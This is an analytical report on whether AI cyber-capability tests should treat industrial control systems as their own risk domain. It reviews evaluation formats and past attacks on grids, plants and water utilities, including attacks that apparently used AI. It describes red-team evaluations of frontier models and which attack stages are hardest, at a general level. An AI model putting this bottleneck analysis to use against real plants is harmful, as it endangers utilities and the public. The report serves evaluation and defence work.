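# Should AI Cyber-Capability Evaluations Test Industrial Control Systems as a Separate Risk Domain?

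## Industrial control systems and how AI cyber abilities are tested

An industrial control system (ICS) is the computer equipment that runs physical processes in places such as water works, electrical substations and production lines. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which covers all hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, from building ventilation to railway signals. Information technology (IT), by contrast, covers the office networks, servers, databases and web applications of ordinary business computing.

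AI developers and government institutes test how well frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can carry out cyberattacks. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) points out that these tests overwhelmingly use IT targets. An attack on a pumping station has much in common with an attack on an office network, but the attacker's target is a pump and a tank rather than a file. How far results from IT tests apply to control systems depends on how those systems work, how attacks on them unfold, and what each kind of test measures.

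### A control loop

In a simple industrial control system, a pump fills a tank that supplies a small town with water. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer programmed to start the pump when the level falls below 40 per cent and stop it at 80 per cent. Engineers call these two limits set points. The pump is an actuator, the general term for devices such as valves, breakers and motors that act directly on a process. The system forms a closed loop because the pump changes the water level, and the level determines the PLC's next command to the pump.

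The PLC repeats this loop continuously. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes each scan as reading the sensor values, evaluating the control logic and sending new commands to the actuators. A cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. The loop does not need a person to run it, but an operator follows the process on a screen that shows the current level and its history, and can change the set points from there. Large plants layer these loops, so that a supervisory computer sends set points to many local controllers, or a control centre polls pumping stations many miles away by radio.

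If the rule fails and the pump keeps running, a safety system could still stop it. This is a separate controller that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. On the tank, it would have its own level sensor and its own way to cut power to the pump. Safety systems are often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in one does not disable the other, though NIST notes that some modern designs combine the two. A real water tank would probably not have a safety system. *Consider the consequences* (Wyman, 2017), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that they are usually used in hazardous processes such as refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Elsewhere, engineers rely on the control logic and on protective devices that contain no software.

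Wyman arranges these protections in layers. The design of the process comes first, then the control logic with its interlocks (such as a rule that stops a pump when its inlet pressure drops too low), then alarms and the operator's response, then the safety system. Relief valves and circuit breakers come next, followed by dikes and other passive barriers, and finally the emergency services. Operators issue wrong commands fairly often, but the layers usually prevent disaster. They also protect against malicious commands, but less reliably. An attack could not reprogram a mechanical switch, but the control logic, alarms and safety system all run on computers, and Wyman warns that a single attack could compromise all three.

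### How OT differs from IT

Office security mainly protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, and staff can usually tolerate a reboot. In a plant, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the process, and even a momentary outage may be unacceptable. NIST rejects any security measure that impairs safety.

This order of priorities slows maintenance. Both the vendor and the plant's owner have to test a software update thoroughly before anyone installs it, and the owner has to schedule the shutdown days or weeks ahead. NIST puts the typical service life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes more, so some plants run on operating systems that their makers no longer support. Older devices may also lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and may not have the memory to add them, so in these respects OT is easier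 to attack than IT.

In other respects it is less familiar. Industrial devices use specialised protocols, some of them proprietary. Even the command to start a pump can differ between PLCs. Zhou and colleagues explain that some controllers identify the command by name and others only by a register number. Keppler and colleagues add that the usual cyber tests are designed for computing environments in which a failed attempt returns an informative error message, whereas industrial equipment may not return one.

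IT and OT differ most in how an attack leads to harm. A flaw in an IT system leads to harm more or less directly, since whoever breaks into a database has the data. Wyman describes harm in OT as a cascade. A false command changes the state of a machine, the machine disturbs the process, the disturbance may damage equipment, and the damage may injure people or cut off a town's water. The cascade can stop at any step. Predicting what a changed setting will do requires process knowledge, an understanding of how that particular plant behaves. According to NIST, OT experts and experts in the physical process often need to talk to each other to work this out.

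The boundary between industrial control systems and IT has blurred, however. Plants have replaced much of their isolated, purpose-built equipment with standard computers, operating systems and network technology, partly so that staff can work remotely. Much of a modern control network is therefore IT equipment, and general hacking skill will get an attacker part of the way through it.

### Three stages of an attack

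Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the familiar example of a cyberattack that damages machinery. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis of its code and target, divides the attack into three layers: an IT layer through which the malware spread, a control-system layer where it manipulated the process, and a physical layer where the damage occurred. The corresponding stages of an attack on an industrial control system are reaching the control network, operating the controller, and causing a lasting physical effect.

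Attackers usually reach the control network by breaking into the office network and working towards the plant from there. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) compares this stage to an ordinary IT breach. Attackers also use it to gather information, because companies keep a great deal of material about their processes and engineering on business networks. They can skip this stage if the target is an exposed device, meaning industrial equipment that anyone can reach directly from the public internet.

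Operating the controller means communicating with the PLC in its own protocol, reading its values and getting it to accept new ones. Zhou and colleagues treat an accepted change as only an intermediate outcome, because the value may not affect the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or the change may be too weak to hold the process in an abnormal state. For example, if someone switches on the pump of a full tank, the control logic switches it off again on the next scan because the tank is full.

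To cause a lasting physical effect, an attacker has to overcome the control logic, the operators and the safety system for long enough to produce it. Assante and Lee argue that an attacker who wants a designed and predictable effect needs detailed knowledge of the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety design. They expect attackers to develop and test their method on similar equipment away from the target, so the attack can come long after the intrusion.

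Assante and Lee themselves count only two stages, the intrusion and the attack on the ICS. Dividing the second stage helps when testing AI models, since a model might be able to change values in a controller but not work out how to use that ability in an attack. A harmful attack also doesn't always need every stage. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption, such as blocking communication with the equipment, as significantly easier than manipulating a process to produce a planned effect, and a utility that can no longer monitor or control its pumps has a problem even if nothing breaks. An intruder can even cause disruption by accident, because sensitive devices may fail when the intruder surveys the network.

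### Test formats

The oldest of the common formats is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle. The model connects to a vulnerable server and must retrieve a string of characters, the flag, that the testers have hidden there. Grading requires only a text comparison. Puzzles from public competitions also come with a human baseline, because many people have already attempted them. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the format's drawbacks. The result is only a yes or no, and solutions circulate online. Most puzzles run on Linux servers in a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, and hardly any include a defender who watches for intruders. Ghanem thinks testers could fix each of these faults separately, but finding a string still does not show that a model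 can cause a physical effect.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt an attack of many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a range that represents a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can count the completed steps, so the score reflects partial progress. A range can also check for an effect instead of a flag, and Ghanem mentions emulating PLC hardware to see whether the model can influence it. In AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the target's network. Ghanem explains that attackers have many ways to gain this access, and the institute is more interested in what a model does afterwards.

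A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real controller to a simulated physical process. In PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues connect commercial PLCs from four manufacturers to a computer that simulates the plant, supplies the sensor readings and responds to the controller's outputs. The simplest plant is a single protected tank with an on-off loop, much like the town's. The model is given network access to the PLC, a description of the process and a harmful objective, and must work out the rest. Before testing a model, the researchers check that the simulated plant stays stable for an hour when left alone and that the objective is attainable, so that they can attribute a failure to the model rather than to a broken test bench. They separately score whether the model reads from the controller, whether it changes a value that matters to the process, and whether the harmful condition then persists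 for 30 seconds. The scores are based on independent recordings of the traffic, the controller and the simulated plant, not on the model's own account. The format does not test how an attacker would gain network access, and the simulated process is simplified.

In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with a benchmark, which grades a model's output on a fixed set of tasks and cannot show how access to the model changes what people achieve. The control group normally keeps ordinary internet access, so that the model is compared with what people could use anyway. Keeping the control group from using AI has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns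 that search engines now contain AI features and that control participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Either would cause the study to understate the model's benefit.

### Uplift and autonomous capability

When a model takes CTFs, cyber ranges and hardware-in-the-loop tests without human help, the results measure its autonomous capability. Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Organisations use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK institute applies it to help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which has rarely used the term, applies it to the change from one model version to the next.

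In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI coding agent on an ordinary IT network, both alone and as an aid to people. They recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched the testers in 20 pairs by experience and gave the agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. The assisted participants made more valid findings on more machines, and more of them obtained findings inside the internal network, although the highest individual scorer worked without the agent. Working alone under the same budget, the agent did not gain a foothold on any internal machine. A failed autonomous test therefore does not rule out uplift, although the comparison involves only one model and a single autonomous run, and a stronger model might well have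 got inside unaided.

Uplift also depends on who receives it. A hacker may know nothing about water treatment, while a disgruntled plant engineer understands the process but may lack the skill to get into the network. A model could help one of them a great deal and the other hardly at all. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the model alone, and the two together, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals.

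### What "a separate risk domain" can mean

Treating OT as a separate risk domain means dealing with attacks on it apart from general cyber risk. The term can refer to three rather different arrangements.

The most modest option is to include OT tasks in a general cyber suite. AISI already does this by testing the same models on its corporate range and on Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on OT.

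A developer or institute can also report an OT score separately, so that an average does not hide a model's results on industrial tasks. CritBench produces such a score because all 81 of its tasks concern digital substations. A score from a test that mixes IT and OT tasks is harder to interpret. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness in OT, because the model had got stuck in the IT sections of the range. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Unless testers report the stages separately, even a result labelled OT may reflect a model's ability to reach the control network more than its ability to operate a controller.

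A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. An OT threshold would set that level for attacks on industrial systems and have its own safeguards, which would apply regardless of the model's general cyber rating. The developer would have to decide whether the threshold refers to uplift or autonomous capability, which of the three stages a model must be able to complete, and what human baseline to use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises many current thresholds for not specifying whether the people in the comparison already have AI assistance. None of the three arrangements requires the next. An institute can run OT tasks without publishing a separate score, and a developer can publish a score without tying any safeguard to it.

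## Past attacks that needed knowledge of the plant

Investigators have documented only a handful of cyberattacks meant to cause a particular physical effect, such as a blackout or a broken machine. Most took months to prepare, and several achieved less than the attackers seem to have intended. These attacks are the best evidence of which parts of such an attack are difficult, and therefore which abilities a test of AI models would need to measure.

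### Stuxnet

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had no direct internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on portable drives or contractors' computers. Its earliest known version dates from 2007, three years before a security company in Belarus discovered the malware. Iran's centrifuges often broke down, so the plant had a system that isolated failing machines and relieved excess pressure. The early version used this system against the centrifuges and showed the operators a recording of normal readings. A later version changed the speed of the rotors instead.

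Langner concludes that the attackers meant to wear the centrifuges out gradually, because a sudden mass failure would have exposed them. To do this, they had to know how much stress a rotor could survive. He also infers that they tested the malware on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas, since empty ones respond differently. Outside analysts estimate that the plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009 and attribute much of the loss to Stuxnet, but Iran has not published a full account of the damage.

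### The Ukrainian grid attacks

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. It was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, traces the attack back to March 2015. After office staff opened infected email attachments, the attackers stole passwords and used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control networks. They then opened breakers at at least 27 substations from the operators' screens. The investigators saw no sign that the attackers had exploited a software vulnerability.

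The attackers needed little electrical engineering to cause the blackout, because opening a breaker has an obvious effect. They did need to learn the control software, which differed at each of the three companies. They also prepared to slow the recovery by disabling the devices that relayed commands to the substations, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on similar equipment of their own. Even so, the companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, and the study rates the effect on the Ukrainian power system as low.

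The next attack relied on specialised malware. At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a Kyiv substation run by the national grid operator lost power. According to Slowik (2018), the operator switched to manual control and began restoring supply within 30 minutes. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the malware as built specifically for electric grids and designed for reuse in other countries. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) considers the malware's direct effects unimpressive given those capabilities.

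Dragos later reassessed the attack and concluded that the blackout was only the first step. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, devices that detect an electrical fault and disconnect the line before the fault damages equipment. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, operators hurrying to restore power might have reconnected unprotected lines. SecurityWeek reports that Joe Slowik, who carried out the reassessment, believes the attackers hoped for wider outages and physical destruction. He inferred this aim from the malware and the sequence of events, so the aim is less certain than the outage itself.

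In October 2022, Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russia, caused another outage in Ukraine, this time without malware made for the grid. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the attackers probably tripped the substation's breakers with tools already present in its control system. Nobody has established how they got in. Urgent Communications' *Sandworm cyberattackers down Ukrainian power grid during missile strikes* dates the first breach to June or earlier, and Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike* reports that the attackers may have had access to the supervisory system for up to three months. Two days after the outage, the attackers released file-destroying malware in the IT systems, which caused further disruption and removed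 evidence.

### Triton

Triton, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was the first known malware built to tamper with a safety system. The security company FireEye reported that the attackers had spent almost a year in the owner's networks before they reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They had also worked out the manufacturer's proprietary protocol, and probably needed a controller of the same type to experiment on.

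In August 2017, while the attackers were interfering with the safety controllers, the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. A similar shutdown two months earlier had been mistaken for an equipment failure. The August shutdown led investigators to the malware.

The attackers' purpose remains uncertain. They also had access to the ordinary control system, so they may have been preparing to create a dangerous condition while the safety system was disabled, or they may only have wanted the option to do so later. The owner lost production because of the mistake, but nobody was injured.

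### Pipedream and the Lviv heating outage

In April 2022, US agencies and several security companies described Pipedream, a toolkit for finding and manipulating PLCs from at least two manufacturers. They found it before any known use and did not explain how. A toolkit like this saves an attacker much of the work of learning industrial protocols. The public descriptions don't suggest that it included information about a particular plant, so its user would still have had to work out which values to change and what effect the changes would have.

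The heating outage in Lviv, Ukraine, required much less preparation of this kind. In January 2024, attackers interfered with a municipal heating company's controllers and left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos linked the attack to malware it named FrostyGoop, which communicates with controllers in a common industrial protocol. The attackers had probably entered through an internet-facing router about nine months earlier. They caused the controllers to report false measurements, and the system began to circulate cold water. They did not need to destroy equipment or defeat a safety system to cut off the heat.

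### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck several Polish energy sites at once. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large combined heat and power plant.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing remote-access devices that did not require a second login factor. They disabled the equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control the sites, often after logging in with factory passwords. The operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity generation continued. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

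The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been active in its network since March, and had stolen passwords and shown a particular interest in computers connected with industrial control. On 29 December they released a wiper, a program that destroys files. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines, and a second attempt the same day also failed. The attackers also tried to disrupt a manufacturing company that day with a different wiper script. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of that script.

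The attack stopped part of the process at only one of the energy sites, a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. Investigators took more than three months to work out how. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that the attackers had started at a wind farm and crossed into the plant over a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with both sites. The network's configuration let any connected device contact any other. The attackers surveyed the plant for a week, and on the morning of the 29th they stopped three controllers and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

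The plant's operators began recovery work while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control logic from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity. The attackers failed to get into the firewall, and they could not connect to several motor drives, most likely because their survey had been incomplete.

### What made the attacks difficult

The attacks differ a great deal in how much the attackers had to know about the plant.

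| Attack | Way in | Time inside | Plant-specific knowledge | Physical result | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran (found 2010) | Probably portable drives or contractors' computers | Unclear; earliest known version from 2007 | Centrifuge behaviour and the protection system | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, by outside estimates | Secrecy, after the malware spread beyond the plant |
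| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Infected email attachments | More than six months | Control software at three companies; substation devices | About 225,000 customers without power for hours | Manual operation limited the outage |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Not established | Not established | Grid protocols and protective relays | Short outage in Kyiv | Attempt to disable the relays |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Owner's IT network | Almost a year before reaching the safety workstation | Proprietary safety controllers | Process shutdowns, no known damage | Interference triggered the safety system |
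| Pipedream, 2022 | None known | None known | Several types of controller, but no known plant | None | Discovery before use |
| Ukrainian grid, 2022 | Not established | About four months, including up to three in the supervisory system | The substation's control software | Unplanned outage | No failure reported |
| Lviv heating, 2024 | Probably an internet-facing router | About nine months | Heating controllers and their measurements | More than 600 buildings without heat for almost two days | No failure reported |
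| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Internet-facing remote-access devices | At least three weeks at some sites | Types of substation equipment | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | No effect on generation |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Remote access without a second login factor | Possibly nine months | Documents and computers related to industrial control | None | Security software blocked the wiper |
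| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Private mobile network, from a wind farm | 11 days | Which controllers ran important equipment | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Operators recovered quickly; some devices unreachable |

Work on the IT side took up much of the time between first access and disruption in these attacks. The intruders had to get into an office network or a remote-access device, steal passwords, find a route to the control network and avoid detection. General cyber tests measure many of these skills. The elapsed time overstates the effort, however, because an attacker may wait for a cold week or a missile strike. At the smaller Polish plant, the shutdown came only 11 days after the first access. Poor network design also makes the IT work easier. SANS attributes successful attacks on industrial organisations largely to exposed equipment, weak separation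 between networks and poor monitoring.

How much an attacker needs to know about the industrial process depends on the intended effect. Predicting what happens when a breaker opens or a controller stops takes little engineering knowledge, but wearing out a centrifuge without alerting its operators takes far more. Attackers can get some of this knowledge by ordinary hacking. In the Polish campaign, the attackers searched stolen email and cloud storage for files on control systems, network modernisation and technical work at the sites. An AI model that could explain such documents might help an attacker with no industrial background, even if the model had no prior knowledge of the plant.

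Access to equipment for rehearsal matters most when the attacker has only one chance. A state can buy a controller or build a replica of part of a plant. In Poland, attackers loaded damaged software onto some substation controllers. Its version number was not one used at any of the affected sites, which suggests that the attackers had obtained the original elsewhere. It is unknown whether they tested it on real hardware. Failures in other attacks also suggest that rehearsal is hard to do well. The attempt on the relays in Ukraine did not work, and the attackers in Saudi Arabia twice shut down a plant in which they presumably wanted to remain hidden. A language model can advise on a test but cannot supply the equipment, though a good simulation might replace some of it.

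Only a few of the attackers tried to defeat a safety or protection system. Stuxnet took over the protection system at Natanz, the 2016 malware failed to disable the relays, and Triton set off the safety system it was meant to subvert. In Poland, the attackers shut down protection relays in two cases, according to CERT Polska, but electricity generation continued. A safety system usually responds to danger by stopping the process, so it offers little protection against an attacker who wants the process stopped. Attackers need to defeat one to cause an explosion or a toxic release, but not to cause a blackout or a loss of heating.

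### Know-how and physical damage

Kaspersky's industrial security team reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026 and described many of the attempts to tamper with industrial equipment as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues more broadly that attackers who damage machinery differ from those who only gain access to it in how well they understand the machine, rather than in nationality or motive. The article presents this as the pattern behind Kaspersky's findings, but most of the reasoning is its own.

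The Help Net Security article's main example is an attack on an Israeli food producer. An intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding. According to the article, sending the commands was easy, but knowing that they would ruin the compressors took an understanding of refrigeration. The article places fast16, a sabotage program from 2005, at the far end of the scale. Fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations, in some cases only when the calculations concerned nuclear weapons, and did not tamper with machinery.

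The contrasting case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts* (2026) reports that an error in the malware's location check prevents it from activating. Help Net Security adds that the malware has code to spread itself, but its industrial functions are incomplete.

These examples only partly support the argument. An ordinary programming mistake stops ZionSiphon, although its unfinished industrial code suggests a lack of expertise. The evidence that the food plant intruder had such knowledge is mainly the damage itself, but someone could also break a machine by changing settings without understanding them. Know-how is also not the only constraint. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026), a separate review by the same team, reports that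 the organisations that suffered most had neglected the security of their automation systems, usually for economic reasons. Weakly protected equipment also attracts low-skill attackers, who may cause disruption without a plan for the process.

The older cases are stronger evidence that attackers need knowledge of the plant, but only for some kinds of attack. Designing Stuxnet required a detailed understanding of centrifuges, and the attempted attack on Ukrainian relays depended on knowing how grid operators restore power. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine required much less knowledge of this kind. Attackers seem to need process knowledge more for planned, lasting damage than for interrupting a service.

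### Stopping a service from the business network

The Colonial Pipeline attack shows that an attacker may need to know little about the equipment to cause a shutdown. The pipeline carried almost half of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast. In late April 2021, criminals used a stolen password to log in through an old remote-access account, and in May they installed ransomware on the company's business computers. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, partly to keep the malware from reaching the control systems. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached those systems.

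The pipeline was shut for about five days, and panic buying emptied filling stations across the south-eastern United States. The criminals wanted a ransom and did not need to understand pumps, pressures or safety systems. An ordinary test of IT attacks would cover most of the skills they used.

In a similar case in Australia in June 2026, a cyberattack on Mackay Sugar halted milling and cane haulage at two mills during the harvest. The company later found evidence of unauthorised access to parts of its IT environment, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT, and all three of its mills were operating again by 26 June. Growers had to stop harvesting because the business depended on its logistics systems as well as its machines.

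These incidents weaken any claim that physical disruption requires specialised industrial skill, but they do not show how easily an attacker could cause lasting physical damage. Colonial's managers chose when to stop the pipeline and could restart it once they trusted their systems, whereas an operator with broken compressors or centrifuges has to replace them before restarting.

### Limits of the record

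The record contains roughly ten cases over about 15 years, too few to estimate reliably how often each bottleneck stops an attack. Governments or security researchers say or suspect that states carried out most of them. States can hire engineers, buy spare controllers and spend months preparing, so their successes are weak evidence of what a criminal group could do, or of how much an AI model would help a group without those resources.

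Much of the technical evidence is also secret or lost. A US government team visited Ukraine after the 2015 blackout and interviewed staff at six organisations. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US cybersecurity agency's account of the visit, states that the team could not independently review the technical evidence, although the interviews and documents agreed. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers damaged the device they had used to get in. The operators then reset the controllers to get the plant running, which erased the logs.

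Some attacks may never enter the record because they look like accidents. Maintenance work was under way at the same Polish power plant when the attack shut it down, and the owner first blamed a contractor's engineers. CERT Polska investigated the shutdown as a possible attack only because the team knew about the other incidents that day.

Failed attacks are even easier to miss. Marcin Dudek, head of CERT Polska, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, that he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. Yet in April 2026 Sweden's minister for civil defence disclosed that hackers had tried to disrupt a thermal power plant a year earlier. The minister did not name the plant, but Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that its built-in protection stopped the attack.

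## Recent attacks on exposed equipment and the use of AI in them

Attackers who target an exposed controller can skip most of the preparation that Stuxnet and Triton required. Since 2023, they have disrupted water utilities and other sites this way without first breaking into an office network, and often without showing any understanding of how the plant works. Investigators have also begun to find that attackers used AI models in attempts against industrial equipment. Nobody has confirmed physical harm in the two best-documented of these cases.

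### Disruption without much skill

In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began attacking small controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. Many were open to the internet and still had their factory password. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA and four other US agencies, reports at least 75 compromised devices. The attackers replaced the control logic with their own code, which investigators still find on some controllers. The best-known victim, the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, had to run a pumping station by hand, but its customers did not lose water.

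An attack on a Norwegian dam in April 2025 was simpler still. The attackers opened a valve at Lake Risevatnet, in western Norway, releasing about 500 litres of water a second for about four hours. The operator suspected that they had got past a weak password on the valve's online control panel. The river below could carry far more water than that, and nobody was hurt. In August, the head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

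The US agencies' advisory AA26-097A mainly describes a newer campaign by an Iranian-affiliated group, which has disrupted controllers at local government, water and energy sites since at least March 2026. The attackers rented servers and used the manufacturers' engineering software to connect to controllers left open to the internet. Help Net Security notes that this does not require a software flaw. The attackers copied the controllers' programs and falsified the values on operators' screens. The attacks disrupted some victims' operations and caused financial losses. When the agencies first published the advisory in April, it mainly covered Rockwell controllers. They added Schneider Electric and Siemens equipment in July.

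The July update also makes the campaign look less crude. At one US site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the ordinary control logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies found other changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning its operators. Getting in was about as easy as it had been with the Unitronics devices, but someone then had to work out which parts of the victim's program to alter. A copy of that program can supply some of the process knowledge that other attackers spent months collecting. The agencies do not explain how the attackers chose their changes, and they report no injuries or broken equipment.

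The largest wave of attacks so far came in the summer. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press that more than 30 Minnesota water systems were attacked on 26 and 27 July. By 30 July, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency had counted incidents in at least seven states (*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* cites a later ABC News report that puts the number of states at 12 or more.

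The attackers reached two families of small Rockwell controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, which locked the utilities out of monitoring their equipment and, in some cases, operating it. The attacks required no knowledge of pumps or pressures, but the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In Plymouth, the affected equipment served two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, according to Forescout, a security company that studied the attacks. In Braham, the attackers shut down the water plant's controls. No Minnesota city reported a decline in water quality, although CISA, in an alert summarised in Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026), linked the wider activity to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

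Very similar intrusions caused serious trouble at one utility and little at another. The FBI and EPA attribute the difference to the model of controller, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. These are all properties of the target, so a test of a human or AI attacker's ability would not capture them.

Investigators have not fully established how the attackers got in or who they were. Contractors had set up similar networks at several utilities, so a method that worked at one could work at others. Minnesota's IT agency told The Hacker News (2026) that it had found similarities in how the attackers reached the systems, but it withheld the details. CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems* quotes Sai Molige of Forescout, who described the evidence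 as consistent with "opportunistic, at-scale exploitation" and not with a months-long intrusion or custom malware. But Braham's officials reported malware, which fits that description less well.

US intelligence agencies consider Iran the likely culprit, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The public evidence is weaker. DiMolfetta (2026) obtained a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran but did not directly present evidence of its involvement (*CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). Forescout sees similarities with the Iranian-affiliated campaign but no confirmed link.

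The FBI and EPA notice does not mention AI, and AA26-097A does not report its use. Attackers may have used it without leaving a trace. But on the available evidence, people can disrupt dozens of utilities in two days without AI, and an estimate of uplift has to start from that baseline.

### Counting exposed devices

On 3 August 2026, Forescout queried Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 4,407 Rockwell controllers that anyone could contact over the internet using an industrial protocol, down from a peak of 7,814 in March 2020. Of the 4,407, 2,844 were in the United States, most of them on mobile phone networks. Censys, which runs its own index, published similar figures that week. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, a study for the security company Flare, Cheek (2026) got a much lower US figure from one collection of data, but a figure close to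 the others from a month of data.

| Source | Date | Method | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forescout | 3 August 2026 | One query of Shodan | 4,407 | 2,844 |
| Censys | 30 July 2026 | Devices in its own index that identify themselves as Rockwell equipment | 4,148 | 2,945 |
| Cheek, single collection | July to August 2026 | Existing scan data, with decoys removed | Not counted | 1,512 |
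| Cheek, month-long collection | 5 July to 4 August 2026 | The same, accumulated over the month | Not counted | 2,810 |

Cheek explains why the counts disagree. A site with several devices can occupy several internet addresses, and 434 sampled addresses appeared to belong to 285 installations. About a third of the worldwide Censys entries showed the software of a cellular modem rather than that of the controller behind it. By looking for repeated serial numbers, Cheek also found 57 entries that were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Many devices drop off the network and return, so a month of data yields almost twice as many devices as a single collection.

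Cheek adjusts the Censys figure for shared sites and estimates with moderate confidence that 1,600 to 2,100 separate US installations are reachable at any moment. The main counts omit some older controllers that use a different protocol. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), written for water utilities, adds that contractors set up much of this equipment without entering it in the utility's inventory, so the owner may not know it is exposed.

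Even a perfect count of reachable controllers would not show how many an attacker could use to do harm. A scan shows that a device responds and usually what model it is, but not whether it has a good password, whether a physical switch blocks remote changes to its program, or what the controller does. A controller that reports the level in a water tower can look the same from outside as one that runs the pumps. Even if an attacker changes a value, the change may have no lasting effect. Forescout found 22 exposed controllers in cities affected by the July attacks but could not confirm that attackers had touched any of them.

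Traffic data also suggest that contact with industrial devices is far more common than interference. From September to November 2025, the network security company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to write values came from one machine. The people behind the read requests may still have intended harm, because reading values is also the first step towards interference.

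Exposure counts also leave out control systems that are invisible from the internet but may be reachable from the owner's office network. The attacker in Monterrey came across one that way.

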